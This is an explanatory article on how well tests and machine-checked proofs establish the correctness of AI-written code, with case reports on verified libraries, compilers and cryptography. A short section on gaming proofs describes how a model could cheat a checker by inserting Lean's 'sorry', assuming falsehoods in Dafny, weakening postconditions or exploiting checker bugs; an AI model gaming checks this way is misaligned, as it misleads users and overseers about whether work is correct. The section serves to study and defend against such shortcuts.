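For the third question, they used their own system, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. It produced 1,080 fully verified Rust programs for one benchmark, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a second benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but the researchers note that the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could also have caused the failures.

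Even the programs that passed often had poor specifications. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the tests. Only 535 of them, or 41%, also had a precondition that matched the reference and a postcondition that accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The rest were probably correct, but their proofs established less than the user would assume.

### Examples that test a specification

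*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, also uses the sorting rule that requires only that the output be in order. The essay recommends moving from individual examples to general properties, and illustrates this by replacing two ordinary tests of a sorting function with a property-based test of that rule. A function that always returns an empty list passes the new test on every input but fails both of the old ones, the first of which requires 1, 3, 2 to become 1, 2, 3.

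An example with a known answer can therefore catch a mistake in a general rule, including one that somebody intends to prove. Testing a specification takes positive examples, which it should accept, and negative examples, which it should reject. If it rejects a positive example, it is too strict, and if it accepts a negative one, it is too weak.

One Verina task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. Counting positions from 0, removing position 2 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. Ye and colleagues altered this correct answer to make three negative examples:

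- 1, 2, 4 has the wrong length.
- 2, 2, 4, 5 changes an item before the removed one.
- 1, 2, 4, 4 changes an item after it.

Each example violates a different part of the postcondition, so a model's specification will accept one of the wrong answers if it leaves out a part. Altering correct answers in this way doesn't require guessing the flaw in advance. For instance, deleting any number from a correctly sorted list would expose the incomplete sorting rule.

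*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) measures how many wrong specifications such examples catch. Students learning Alloy, a language for describing structures such as who teaches which course, had written thousands of wrong specifications for 43 short requirements. GPT-5 wrote positive and negative examples based only on the English requirements and a description of the data. With one example of each kind, the tests missed an average of 38.1% of the wrong specifications per requirement. With three of each they missed 9.9%, and with five of each 6.4%.

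One of the requirements was "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5's positive example was a student enrolled in a course, and its negative example included a professor who was not a student but was enrolled in two courses. Some students wrote a specification under which no professor can be enrolled. This specification handles both examples correctly but is wrong, because in this exercise a person can be a student and a professor at once. A positive example in which such a person was enrolled in a course would have exposed the error.

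The 6.4% is somewhat too favourable, because it covers only the 35 requirements for which all ten of GPT-5's examples were valid. Some of its invalid examples came from misreading the requirement. For "A professor cannot teach colleagues", it repeatedly took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had. In the exercise, the word means professors who teach a course together. A model that writes both the specification and the examples can repeat such a misreading in both, just as it can when it writes both the code and the tests.

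For most of the requirements, two well-chosen examples of each kind would have caught every wrong specification in the collection. Cunha and Macedo could show this only because they already had the wrong specifications. Budd and Angluin's adequate tests have the same limitation for programs. Proving a program correct therefore moves the need for good examples from the program to the specification, which is often shorter.

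### Whether proofs can be gamed

Amrollahi and colleagues warn that models trained on test results could learn to game the tests, and they consider the objection that models could learn to game proofs too. They reply that a proof checker applies fixed rules, so a model could cheat only by exploiting a bug in the checker or by proving something other than what the user wanted. They regard bugs in the checker as rare, so the main remaining risk is a specification that does not match the user's intent.

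A model can also cheat in more mundane ways. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", and Dafny lets a programmer tell the verifier to assume something false, after which any postcondition follows. Bursuc and colleagues screened their models' answers for both tricks and prevented the models from replacing the postcondition with one that is always true. Simple checks can block such shortcuts, provided that someone has anticipated the shortcuts.

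To deal with weak specifications, Amrollahi and colleagues rely on human review, which they consider easier for a specification than for a test suite. A reader has to infer the general rule from the examples in a test suite, whereas a specification is one explicit statement. Reviewers may disagree about whether it is what the user wanted, but not about what it requires. The paper's own partial rule for derangements, for example, is short enough for a careful reader to see what it leaves out.

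Review can find errors in an explicit specification, but less reliably than this reply suggests. CLEVER's specifications were just as explicit, and half of them were wrong, which went unnoticed until agents tried to prove things about them. Explicitness helps more once somebody has found the error, because a corrected specification applies to every input and every later version of the program, while a new test covers only one more input.

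The risk is greatest when the same model writes the specification and the proof, because it can make its own task easier, deliberately or not. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this and want human experts to review every specification when a benchmark is built. Ye and colleagues let a model write its own specification but require it to prove that its program meets the reference specification.

This is practical for benchmark designers, who write a specification once and use it to judge many models. An ordinary software team has to write new specifications whenever the requirements change. *The Specification Spectrum* warns that for messy real-world applications, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. Verina's small tasks only partly support this. The median specification has four lines and the median program nine, but the longest specification has 62 lines,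 while no program has more than 38.

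## Case reports: bugs found in and around verified programs

Most programs in the proof benchmarks fit on one page. A few much larger programs also have machine-checked proofs, and testers have found bugs in them. Judging such a bug requires knowing what had been proved, what the proof assumed, and which part of the software contained the fault.

### A compression library that agents wrote and proved

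Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that when lean-zip compresses any sequence of bytes shorter than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, it returns the original bytes without an error.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a blogger had a Claude agent attack the library in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 runs, with tools watching for memory errors. They found none in the verified code, but they did find two bugs elsewhere.

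Both bugs involve the size that a ZIP archive gives for each file inside it. No theorems cover the part of lean-zip that reads archives. This part requests as much memory as the stated size without checking the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that lists a file size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program.

The other bug is in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If the archive gives a file's size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads the file into them with no effective limit, so the data can overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug.

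The clean result for the verified code is limited evidence about the theorem. The theorem is about getting the right bytes back, but the fuzzers checked for crashes and memory errors, most of which Lean prevents in any program. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system.

The blogger also calls decompression "exactly the inverse of compression", but the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The library also has proofs about the compressed format and its checksums.

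### CompCert and six years of computing time

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues tested it with random programs generated by Csmith. Unlike the lean-zip fuzzers, Csmith can expose wrong results as well as crashes, so it tested the property that the developers had proved.

The first bug appeared when a program compared −1 with a true-or-false expression, which in C has the value 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the program should have returned 1, but it returned 0 when compiled with CompCert. CompCert had evidently treated the numbers as unsigned, so −1 became 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting whole numbers.

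Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the field for that number has only 16 bits and can't hold anything below −32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof assumed a processor without it. The harm was small because the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction.

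Csmith also crashed CompCert a handful of times. But after about six years of processor time, it had found none of the optimiser bugs it found in every other compiler. In early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no bugs that produced incorrect code.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest case so far, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The project began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. OSS-Fuzz needs at least one *fuzz target* for each library, a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to the library.

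EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 fuzz targets, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them.

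The proofs remove the need to sample inputs, but they use the same weak oracle as the fuzzer. A proof checks a library's answers only against the assertions that the developer of the fuzz target wrote.

The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified logical description of Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists risks that the proofs leave out: faults involving several threads, libraries that the system loads when the program starts, and hardware faults.

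Few people run the programs that Claude verified, which are RISC-V versions that use musl, a small implementation of C's standard functions. Anthropic notes that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different implementation, glibc (cited in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Many bugs in C code affect every processor, so fixing them helps those users too. But the guarantee doesn't cover their compiled programs, which contain different instructions.

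The search for proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. All 123 libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, so this is strong evidence that long fuzzing can leave serious faults in place. The total doesn't show how common such faults are, since some libraries may have had many bugs and others none.

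Reported proof sizes differ widely. OpenNET gives about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) cites the same Anthropic publication for "a billion lines". The lower figure fits the other numbers better, because 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total about 143 million.

Two smaller results from the project establish more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in about 850. OpenNET reports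 that these were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed the differences because it covered only whether the interpreter matched the description.

### Signal, a teaching kernel and one particular processor

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Press accounts put the figure at more than six million lines. The work covered a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

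People decided what the agents should prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) describes how DeepMind tested the system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is mutation testing applied to a specification. It shows that the specification was strong enough to reject both bugs, although two known bugs are a small sample. A proof of insecurity is also conclusive, unlike a failed attempt to prove security.

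*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports the verification of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof, written by agents, has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, roughly 240 for each line of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel. It also uncovered a bug in the Sail model of RISC-V, a formal description of what the processor's instructions do, and another in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean.

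The researchers caution that they proved one precise theorem, not the vague claim that xv6 is "correct or bug-free". They also list what they trust without proof: the Rocq checker and their model of the hardware, including its shared memory and attached devices.

Leip works for Zellic, a security firm that is trying to bring such proofs to the x86 processors and glibc library that most people use, which are harder to verify. One text-comparison function takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl and 316 in the version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor. Zellic proved that whenever a small program reaches its main part, it ends in a specified way. But the theorem does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up. It also assumes one specific processor, no outside interference, and that requests for more memory always succeed. Someone told only that the program was "verified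 end to end" would probably not expect these exceptions.

### The dispute over Cryspen's cryptography

Cryspen maintains libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library in Rust. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, which sells security services, published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat. This can let an attacker forge or read messages.

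A week later Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he attributes one recent bug to a fallback he had written for certain processors, and another to an unverified wrapper around older code. He doesn't discuss the message counter.

He compares this with HACL*, an older verified library that he helped to develop and that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines (just over 1% of the total) of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers found errors in the specifications twice. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often than that.

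Symbolic Software answered the same day. Its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three errors in the verification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and two of them are in the specification.

One of these concerns rounding. To save space, ML-KEM stores numbers with only d bits of precision. To restore a number, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. This rounding requires adding half the divisor before dividing, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. Instead it added 1,664, the right amount for the reverse operation. With d = 1, the specification turns 0 into 832 instead of 0. Testing the specification on zero would have exposed this error.

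The other specification error left out a conversion, so the specification for encryption added numbers that were in two incompatible representations. The Rust program was right in both cases.

The third error is in a lemma, an intermediate step of a proof. It states that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never larger than 1. The proof tool would have rejected this, but Cryspen's default settings made it accept slow proofs without checking them. The library's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

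Symbolic Software calls these bugs in verified code, but by its own account the code worked and no tool had checked the relevant proofs. The findings therefore don't refute Bhargavan's narrow claim, but they show that the documentation was wrong, which matters more to a user who relies on it. They also conflict with his statement that every change to the repository must re-verify all the code, because Symbolic Software found no automatic check that included the slow proofs.

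Symbolic Software also overstates its case in two places. It argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. But the program and the specification give different answers, so no valid proof could show that they agree, and attempting one would have exposed the error. It then writes that the faulty rounding gives the wrong result for every input at each precision the standard uses. That is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits, but with 11 bits the specification is wrong for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and it correctly turns zero into zero.

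Both companies have a commercial interest. Cryspen's reputation depends on its verified code, and Symbolic Software's post ends with an invitation to hire the firm. Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Bhargavan doesn't mention this in his post, but asks reviewers to be constructive and patient.

### Bugs in proof checkers

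A fault in the proof checker could undermine any of these results. In logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so if a checker accepts a proof of one false statement, someone can use that statement to prove any theorem about any program, including that a plainly wrong program is correct.

In March 2026 a search for such false proofs found several that Rocq accepted and none that Lean's official checker accepted. This doesn't mean that the Rocq proofs about xv6 or the 123 libraries are wrong, because a proof is affected only if it uses the checker's faulty feature, and one written in good faith is unlikely to use it in the way that produces a contradiction. The risk is greater when a model searches for anything the checker will accept, because it could exploit the fault without anyone intending it. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind,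 and that a validation tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to check them.

### Where the bugs were

The following table leaves out the bugs that agents found and could repair while trying to prove xv6 and the 123 libraries correct.

| Place | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Parts that nobody had verified | lean-zip's archive reader; six bugs in CompCert's front end; HACL*'s connecting code; a fallback and a wrapper in libcrux |
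| Specification | Two errors in HACL*; two in libcrux's description of ML-KEM |
| Runtime or machine model | Lean's memory allocation; the PowerPC limit missing from CompCert (two bugs); Sail's RISC-V model and its translation into Lean |
| Proof checker | Several false proofs that Rocq accepted |

The false lemma in libcrux counts as an unverified part because no tool had checked it. No program in these cases violated a theorem whose proof had been fully checked, except where the machine model was wrong. This is to be expected if the checkers work. The practical question is how much of a program's behaviour depends on the items in the table.

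Faults in unverified parts were often the easiest to address, because developers could test those parts more thoroughly or extend the proof to them, as CompCert's developer did. A runtime fault affects far more software. The fault in Lean's runtime could affect any Lean program that reads a file using a size chosen by someone else.

Some properties were missing from the specification. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker who can measure differences in timing may be able to work out the key. Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn carefully written code into code whose timing depends on the key, and Cryspen doesn't prove that this hasn't happened. Proofs about compiled programs, like Zellic's, don't rely on the compiler being correct, but somebody still has to state the timing requirement and describe the processor's timing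 accurately.

### Whether anyone can check a claim of verification

Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing and verification, argues that bug reports are more trustworthy than claims of verification. A person can check a bug report by running the program on one input and seeing it fail. A claim of verification covers all inputs, and it can be wrong because of a mistake in a definition, in the model of the machine or in the checker. The proof itself needs no human review, but these other parts do, and reviewing them is hard.

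Keles describes himself as very optimistic about verification, but he wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. He argues that readers could once assume a verified compiler or kernel came with a meaningful theorem, because the work took years and researchers' reputations depended on it. That assumption is no longer safe now that models can produce proofs in large numbers.

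The lean-zip case supports him. Anyone with Lean could reproduce the runtime bug with five lines of code, but to learn that the proofs didn't cover the archive reader, a user would have had to look through the library and notice that this part had no theorems. Cryspen's documentation was worse, because it listed a module as verified when the default settings skipped the proof.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had a model restate the code of a software kit in Lean and got 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Developers can examine each change separately. But Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, point out that this doesn't show that the original code is correct, because a proof about the Lean version applies only to that version.

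Bug reports can also be hard to check. One of Regehr's apparent compiler bugs came from a program with undefined behaviour, which only someone who knew the C standard could recognise. Confirming the errors in the ML-KEM specification takes some mathematics. A bug report needs a specification just as a proof does, but the specification only has to determine the correct behaviour in one case.

Verification claims can also be made easier to check. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environments in which programs run, acknowledges that Anthropic and Theorem have published their proofs. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run the checker again. Lean and Rocq can list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes skipped steps. Leip argues that part of the hard work has to be done only once, because many proofs can share one checker and one model of the processor.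 A fault in a shared model would affect all of those proofs, but more people would have a reason to look for it.

This doesn't remove the main difficulty Keles raises, which is that a person has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one. He points out that even for proofs about compiled programs, the trusted part is still large, since it includes the processor and the way Linux runs a process. In an earlier post, from December 2025, Keles recommended combining proof with random testing. In one such method, developers prove a simple version of a program correct, write a faster version for real use, and compare the two on random inputs. The 1.7 million Python programs served a similar purpose, since they tested the part of the work that the proof had assumed to be correct.

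### No comparison of defect rates

These cases don't show how many fewer bugs a team would have if it verified its code. Measuring that would require counting the bugs in a verified program and in a similar unverified one after equally thorough searches. The blogger who fuzzed lean-zip doesn't report running the same fuzzers for the same time on an unverified Lean library written by the same agents. Without that comparison, the clean result might be due to the proofs, to Lean or to the quality of the agents' code.

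CompCert offers the closest comparison between verified and unverified code, because Yang and colleagues tested it and several other compilers with the same generator, Csmith. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. These counts are not defect rates, because both compilers are much larger than CompCert and optimise more aggressively, and they received most of the testing because their developers fixed bugs quickly. A comparison within CompCert is more convincing. Csmith found wrong code from the unverified front end but none from the verified optimiser, although most of the bugs it found in other compilers were in their optimisers. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the proof, because the front end and the optimiser do different work.

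Published cases are also a biased sample. A bug in a verified program attracts interest, and so does a company's announcement that its model has verified a well-known app. People have less reason to write about a verified library that worked as expected or a verification attempt they abandoned.

Agents can now write proofs cheaply enough to make a controlled experiment possible. Researchers could give the same agents the same requirements many times and ask for a proof in a random half of the cases. Testers who don't know which cases included a request for a proof would then search every program for bugs for the same length of time. They would have to count bugs against the original requirements, because counting them against the formal specification would miss any errors in the specification itself.

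## When the code generator changes: new versions, regenerated code and tests that never end

A passed test suite or a valid proof applies only to the exact code that was checked. Teams that use language models replace that code often, because the same model returns different code when somebody repeats a request, and because every few months its vendor releases a new version that makes different mistakes.

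A team can avoid the first kind of change by storing the program it tested, not just the request that produced it. It can't avoid the second kind for long, because most programs need updates and a newer model will write them.

### The same request, a different program

Ouyang (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent ChatGPT the same programming tasks repeatedly and ran the same tests on each answer. For 48% of the tasks in HumanEval, 51% in a second dataset and 76% in a third, no test produced equal outputs across the requests. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to 0 reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Newer models probably vary less on such tasks, since correct programs must produce the same output wherever there is only one right answer. Researchers still allow for this variation. In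 *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), each model solved every task three times to distinguish flaws typical of the model from those that appeared by chance in one sample.

Programmers keep their source code and use a compiler to regenerate the machine instructions for each release. This is safe because an ordinary compiler translates the same source in the same way every time. A team that keeps only its request and has a model rewrite the program for each release has no such assurance, so tests of one version can't guarantee how the next will behave.

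Test results give some statistical evidence about the code generator. Suppose a model writes 300 programs independently for the same request and all of them pass a thorough check. By the 3/e rule, applied to programs instead of inputs, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the programs this model writes for this request would fail the check. When the vendor replaces the model, the team has to start the count again.

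### What a new version changes

When a model changes, its score on automated tests can fall even though its code has improved. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems and submitted the answers to LeetCode, a website that judges programs automatically. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. The June version had been told to return only code, but it added formatting marks that made the programs invalid. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70%, while the March version still scored 52%.

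Newer versions within a model family usually produce fewer bugs overall, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). They don't improve in every respect, though. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared current models with possible replacements on the same Python tasks, using test results, warnings from a code analyser and running times. GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations its code needed. Code from GPT-4o-mini, a later and cheaper model, was up to 80% worse in running time than code from GPT-4o. A test will expose a missing import if it runs a line that needs it, but a test that only compares outputs won't detect that a program has become slower.

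Models also differ substantially in the kinds of error they make, according to *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), which examines 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models. The paper doesn't cover wrong outputs, which are the errors most likely to go unnoticed when a test suite passes.

The largest comparison of security across successive versions, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions in each family. The models wrote 100 programs for each of 119 small tasks, from prompts that didn't mention security. The researchers ran ordinary functional tests on every program, and a separate test that attacked it. In all seven families, the newest flagship model wrote more programs that passed both than the first flagship did. Every family still produced some programs that worked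 but failed the attack.

Some newer models brought back weaknesses that their predecessors had avoided. In one task, code from earlier models searched for the caller's text literally. Code from the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated that text as a regular expression, which is a pattern written in a small specialised language. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text being searched can choose a pair that takes an enormous time to match. Both kinds of program passed the ordinary tests because they found what they were supposed to find. Several weaknesses appear in only one or two of the benchmark's tasks, so one such regression may not be typical of a model's other code. Santos de Moura and colleagues sensibly advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

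### How far to trust a pass

Whether a better model makes a passed suite more trustworthy depends on two quantities. Let p be the share of correct programs among those a model writes for some kind of task, and b the share of its wrong programs that pass the suite. If the suite accepts every correct program, then a share p of all programs pass and are correct, and a share (1 − p)b pass and are wrong. The chance that a passing program is correct is therefore

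p / (p + (1 − p)b).

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (p) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong programs that pass (b) | 5% | 50% |
| All programs that pass | 81% | 95% |
| Wrong programs among those that pass | 1.2% | 5.3% |

For every 1,000 requests, the newer model writes 100 wrong programs instead of 200, but the suite catches only 50% of them instead of 95%. A team that accepts whatever passes therefore ends up with 50 wrong programs instead of 10. With 90% of the newer model's programs correct, a pass would be as trustworthy as before if the suite missed only 11.25% of the wrong ones.

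The value of b depends on both the test suite and the generator, though people often treat it as a measure of the suite's quality. A weak model's wrong program may fail on the first ordinary input, while a strong model's may be right except in one unusual case. The same suite can therefore miss a much larger share of the strong model's mistakes.

### Measured values of b

To measure b, researchers need a more reliable judge than the suite itself. Liu, Xia and colleagues had one in their enlarged HumanEval suite, and the values follow from their published scores if that suite is taken as the truth. Each model wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks:

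| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed but wrong | All wrong programs | b | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 20 | 3 | 147 | 2% | 15% |
| StarCoder | 56 | 8 | 116 | 7% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 16 | 60 | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 20 | 39 | 51% | 14% |

The original tests missed 2% of GPT-J's wrong programs and 51% of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 also wrote far more correct programs. As a result, a program that passed was about as likely to be correct whether it came from GPT-J, the weakest of these models, or GPT-4, the strongest, although the GPT-J figure rests on only three programs. One possible explanation is that about one task in seven has a special case that the original tests leave out and that models tend to overlook even when they can solve the rest of the task.

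In another experiment, a program that passed its tests was much more likely to be correct if a stronger model had written it. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of several test sets with official verdicts on competition problems. Among programs for the hardest problems that passed tests from a dataset called TACO, 18% of those written by a small Qwen model were correct, compared with 34% for a larger Qwen model and 63% for GPT-4o.

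The same study offers one reason why b varies with who or what wrote the program. Of the three models' wrong programs, 30.0% failed because they took too long, compared with 14.9% of people's wrong programs. A suite with only small inputs will miss many slow programs, so it is better suited to testing people's code than these models' code.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured b directly on 195,988 programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Four existing test sets accepted between 7.7% and 12.1% of the wrong programs, and the researchers' own tests accepted 3.7%. On a second set of problems, the researchers' tests accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs written by models. The problems and the model that helped write the tests were also different, so the lower figure doesn't show that models' mistakes are easier to catch.

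A suite can also have a low b because it rejects too many programs, including correct ones. The test set that accepted 7.7% of the wrong programs rejected 46.3% of the correct ones, often because its inputs broke the rules of the problem. To account for this, p must be multiplied by the share of correct programs that pass, in both places where p stands alone in the formula. Half the programs in this experiment were correct, so a program that passed that test set had an 87% chance of being correct, compared with 96% for the researchers' own tests.

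The security results can be read the same way if insecure programs count as wrong. For Google's flagships, they imply that p rose from about 38% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 66% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while b, the share of bad programs that the ordinary tests missed, rose from about 50% to 82%. Yet the chance that a passing program was also secure rose from about 55% to 70%. b is so high because these tests were not meant to detect insecure code.

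None of these comparisons shows a loss of trust as sharp as the one in the invented example. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper of two OpenAI models from July 2026, comes closest. About 19% of its programs worked but failed the attack, compared with about 12% for its predecessor, GPT-5 mini. Luna also wrote fewer secure programs overall than GPT-5 mini.

Different agents can also have different values of b on the same suite. When Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the first-place agent fell to fifth and the second-place agent rose to first. The old ranking partly reflected how often the original tests missed each agent's mistakes.

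A team can't look up b for its own suite and model, but it can directly measure how trustworthy a pass is by having experts examine a random sample of programs that passed. It has to take a new sample after each change of model, and few teams are likely to do that every few months.

### A stream of tests that never ends

If no finite suite is enough, a team might let a machine generate new inputs for as long as the program is in use. Suppose the program stays the same, its answer depends only on its input, and the stream is arranged so that every possible input appears sooner or later. Then the following argument holds:

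1. If the program is wrong, it gives a wrong answer on at least one input.
2. That input has a place in the stream, so the tester reaches it after a finite number of tests.
3. The oracle rejects the answer, which proves that the program is wrong.
4. If the program is correct, every test passes. But however long the tester waits, a wrong program that first fails on the next test would have produced the same results.

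An endless stream of tests can therefore expose any wrong program of this kind, but the tester can never confirm that a program is correct, because there is no limit on how long a wrong one can take to fail.

The third step also requires a failure that the tester can observe. A program that loops forever looks the same as one that needs another minute. If encryption code reveals a key through small differences in its running time, an oracle that compares outputs will accept it on every input in the stream.

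"Sooner or later" can be a very long time. Even at a billion tests a second, trying every input of a function of two 64-bit numbers would take about 10²² years. Random inputs may find a fault much sooner, after 1/e tests on average if the failure rate is e, but the tester doesn't know e and so can't predict how long that will take.

Random testing has to start again with each new program. Suppose a fault affects one input in a trillion, and a team runs a million random tests a second for an hour every night. One night's 3.6 billion tests have a 0.36% chance of finding the fault. If the team keeps the same program for a year, it runs 1.3 trillion tests and has a 73% chance of finding it. Now suppose a model rewrites the program every day, and each version has a new fault that affects one input in a trillion. The team runs just as many tests over the year, but each version gets only one night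 of testing, and on average the team catches about one faulty version out of 365.

If a model changes only a few lines of a large program, most of the earlier evidence may still be relevant. But somebody has to show that the change can't affect the rest, and the test results don't establish that claim about the program's text.

### Compilers that became resistant to a fuzzer

Since 2011, the fuzzer Csmith has given developers of C compilers an almost endless stream of tests. They fixed the bugs it found, and it gradually stopped finding new ones. In July 2019 Regehr wrote that a million tests overnight had found no crash and no miscompilation in LLVM. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson quote this remark in *CSMITHEDGE* and describe such compilers as "immune" to the fuzzer.

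A million tests without a failure put LLVM's failure rate on Csmith's programs below three in a million, but they give no comparable bound for other programs. Using YARPGen, Livinskii and colleagues found more than 220 new bugs in compilers that had already been fuzzed for years: 83 in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler.

Csmith puts every signed addition inside an overflow check, which may have hidden some of these bugs. Compilers have rules for simplifying plain arithmetic, and the checks can prevent those rules from applying, so a bug in such a rule may never show up. YARPGen doesn't need the checks. It also varies how it generates programs from one to the next, for example by favouring certain combinations of operations, so that it keeps finding new bugs for longer.

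According to a report cited by Even-Mendoza and colleagues, LLVM later became resistant to YARPGen as well. Even-Mendoza and colleagues then modified Csmith so that it sometimes relaxes the safety rules, uses other tools to discard results that depend on undefined behaviour, and removes unnecessary checks. The modified version found seven previously unknown miscompilation bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler, while intensive testing with the ordinary Csmith found none.

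A generator can produce tests forever and still never reach some inputs. Csmith, for example, could run forever without generating a program that contains a plain signed addition. A team with a new program may gain more from a second generator built on different principles than from running the first for another month.

The history of GCC and LLVM is still encouraging for testing, because both compilers became much more reliable on the programs that fuzzers can generate. But their developers spent decades repairing the same two code bases. If a model had rewritten LLVM from scratch every year, each rewrite would have discarded the earlier repairs, and only the stored tests would have remained.

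### A suite that grows with each bug

Stored tests are the other kind of endless test set. Whenever somebody finds a bug, the team adds the input that exposed it, along with the correct output, and runs the whole suite on every later version. The suite is always finite, so its practical value depends on whether new programs repeat old mistakes.

Tests that catch one model's mistakes often catch another's. When Liu, Xia and colleagues reduced their large test suite, the most useful tests were those that had caught other models' wrong programs. Adding about four of these per task to the original tests exposed 16 of the 20 wrong GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests. Tests selected for catching artificial faults exposed nine, and those selected for branch coverage exposed four. This is a good reason for a team that changes its model to keep every test that caught the old model's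 mistakes, although these figures come from 2023 models on short tasks.

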